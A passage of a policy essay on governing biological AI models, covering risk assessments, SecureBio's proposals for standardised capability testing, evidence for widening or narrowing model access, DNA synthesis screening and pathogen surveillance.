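Most biological models are harmless, and many come from groups with no lawyer or security specialist. If the law required each group to test its model as thoroughly as Anthropic or OpenAI does, some useful tools would never appear. Regulators would also struggle to write the rules, because many biological tools have no agreed safety test. A national law would not bind developers in other countries, and anyone could still download their models.

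These objections count heavily against a broad licensing system but much less against a short written risk assessment. A group with a simple structure predictor could finish one quickly, and only a model with specific misuse potential would need outside review or restricted hosting. Funders and journals could require this without waiting for a law. Any legal duty to restrict the few high-risk models should come with money for hosting them.

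### SecureBio's case for preparing early

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments should build ways to check models' biological abilities before those abilities jump suddenly. It describes the first Mythos release as an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to give defenders early access. When officials later worried about Fable, they had to improvise. SecureBio thinks improvising would be far more dangerous in biology, where experts disagree more about which abilities are dangerous and harm can spread by itself.

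SecureBio proposes three actions. First, the US government would require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and would offer some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. Second, technical bodies would standardise the tests so that scores are comparable across models. Third, a national standard would keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default, replacing the rules that companies now write for themselves.

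In 2026, Virginia passed a law directing a state commission to study independent organisations that would check AI systems against safety standards. Companies would take part voluntarily and earn a seal of approval.

SecureBio has an interest in this proposal because it sells biological evaluations and would probably get more work from it. The proposal also relies heavily on computer-based tests. SecureBio combines several of them into a Biological Capabilities Index, which has risen across generations of models, but a higher score does not prove that a beginner could do more in a laboratory with a model's help. Standard tests would need to be compared regularly with human trials.

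The June episode is a good reason to agree on responses as well as tests. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, yet the government restricted the model three days after launch. More testing might not have prevented this, because the two sides disagreed about how serious a new finding was. SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next. Its first proposal would also leave out university models that the government neither buys nor uses.

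### Evidence for widening or narrowing access

Developers and regulators could make better decisions about access if they agreed beforehand what evidence would change it, as RAND proposes for its policy triggers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

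A developer has a good case for widening access if, on the same test, a new filter blocks at least as many harmful requests as the old one and fewer harmless ones. Anthropic gave only part of this evidence for its August update to Fable's biology filter. Experience with the first users also helps, but it can't rule out a low rate of misuse. If 500 approved projects produce no known misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, by the rule of three. If the developer would notice only half of all cases, that limit rises to 1.2%. A company that opens a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind, should therefore publish how it looked for misuse as well as how much it found.

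The availability of similar models elsewhere can also justify wider access, but only if they really offer the same dangerous ability.

Confirmed misuse is the clearest reason to narrow access, but developers should not wait for it. A trial might show much greater uplift than earlier tests did, a new agent might make an old protein model easier for beginners to use, or someone might find a way around the safeguards. After June, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for rating such bypasses. It rates them by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them.

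If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon bypass would score low on added ability, because other models could do the same things. A bypass that gave users a wide range of biological help unavailable elsewhere would be a much stronger reason to suspend access. The scale was designed for computer security, so a biological version should also account for how far the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

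A developer that hosts its model can act on a report before confirming it. It might suspend one function for two weeks while outside experts check the report, then restore the function or explain why it won't. Approved scientists should have a way to finish urgent work, since an abrupt shutdown could interrupt research on an outbreak.

### Controls that remain after the weights are public

An attacker with an open-weight model would still need physical materials, so screening DNA orders is the most useful remaining control for many biological threats.

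In the United States, screening is mostly voluntary. Some researchers with federal grants must use suppliers that follow federal standards, but much of the market has no such requirement. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose making screening compulsory for all domestic suppliers and restricting imports from foreign suppliers that do not meet similar standards. They also suggest tax refunds or subsidies to cover the cost.

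Suppliers usually compare an order with lists of known pathogens and toxins, so they may miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything listed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend screening by function, which means predicting what a sequence would do. This works better for AI-designed sequences, but the predictions will sometimes be wrong, and suppliers will need experts to review doubtful orders.

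Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines, and others hire remotely operated laboratories to run experiments. Few binding US rules cover either activity unless federal money or exports are involved. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines, and remote laboratories could verify customers and review risky experiments before starting them.

Governments can also limit the data that people could use to make a public model more dangerous. In January 2025, the United States put export controls on certain advanced laboratory instruments, partly to limit rival countries' ability to generate biological data for AI. The controls don't affect data that is already public, but they may slow the creation of new datasets.

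If these controls fail, early detection can still reduce the harm. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a permanent national system to detect known and unfamiliar pathogens, for example by sequencing genetic material in wastewater. Such a system would also detect natural outbreaks, so it would be worth having even if no one misused a biological model.
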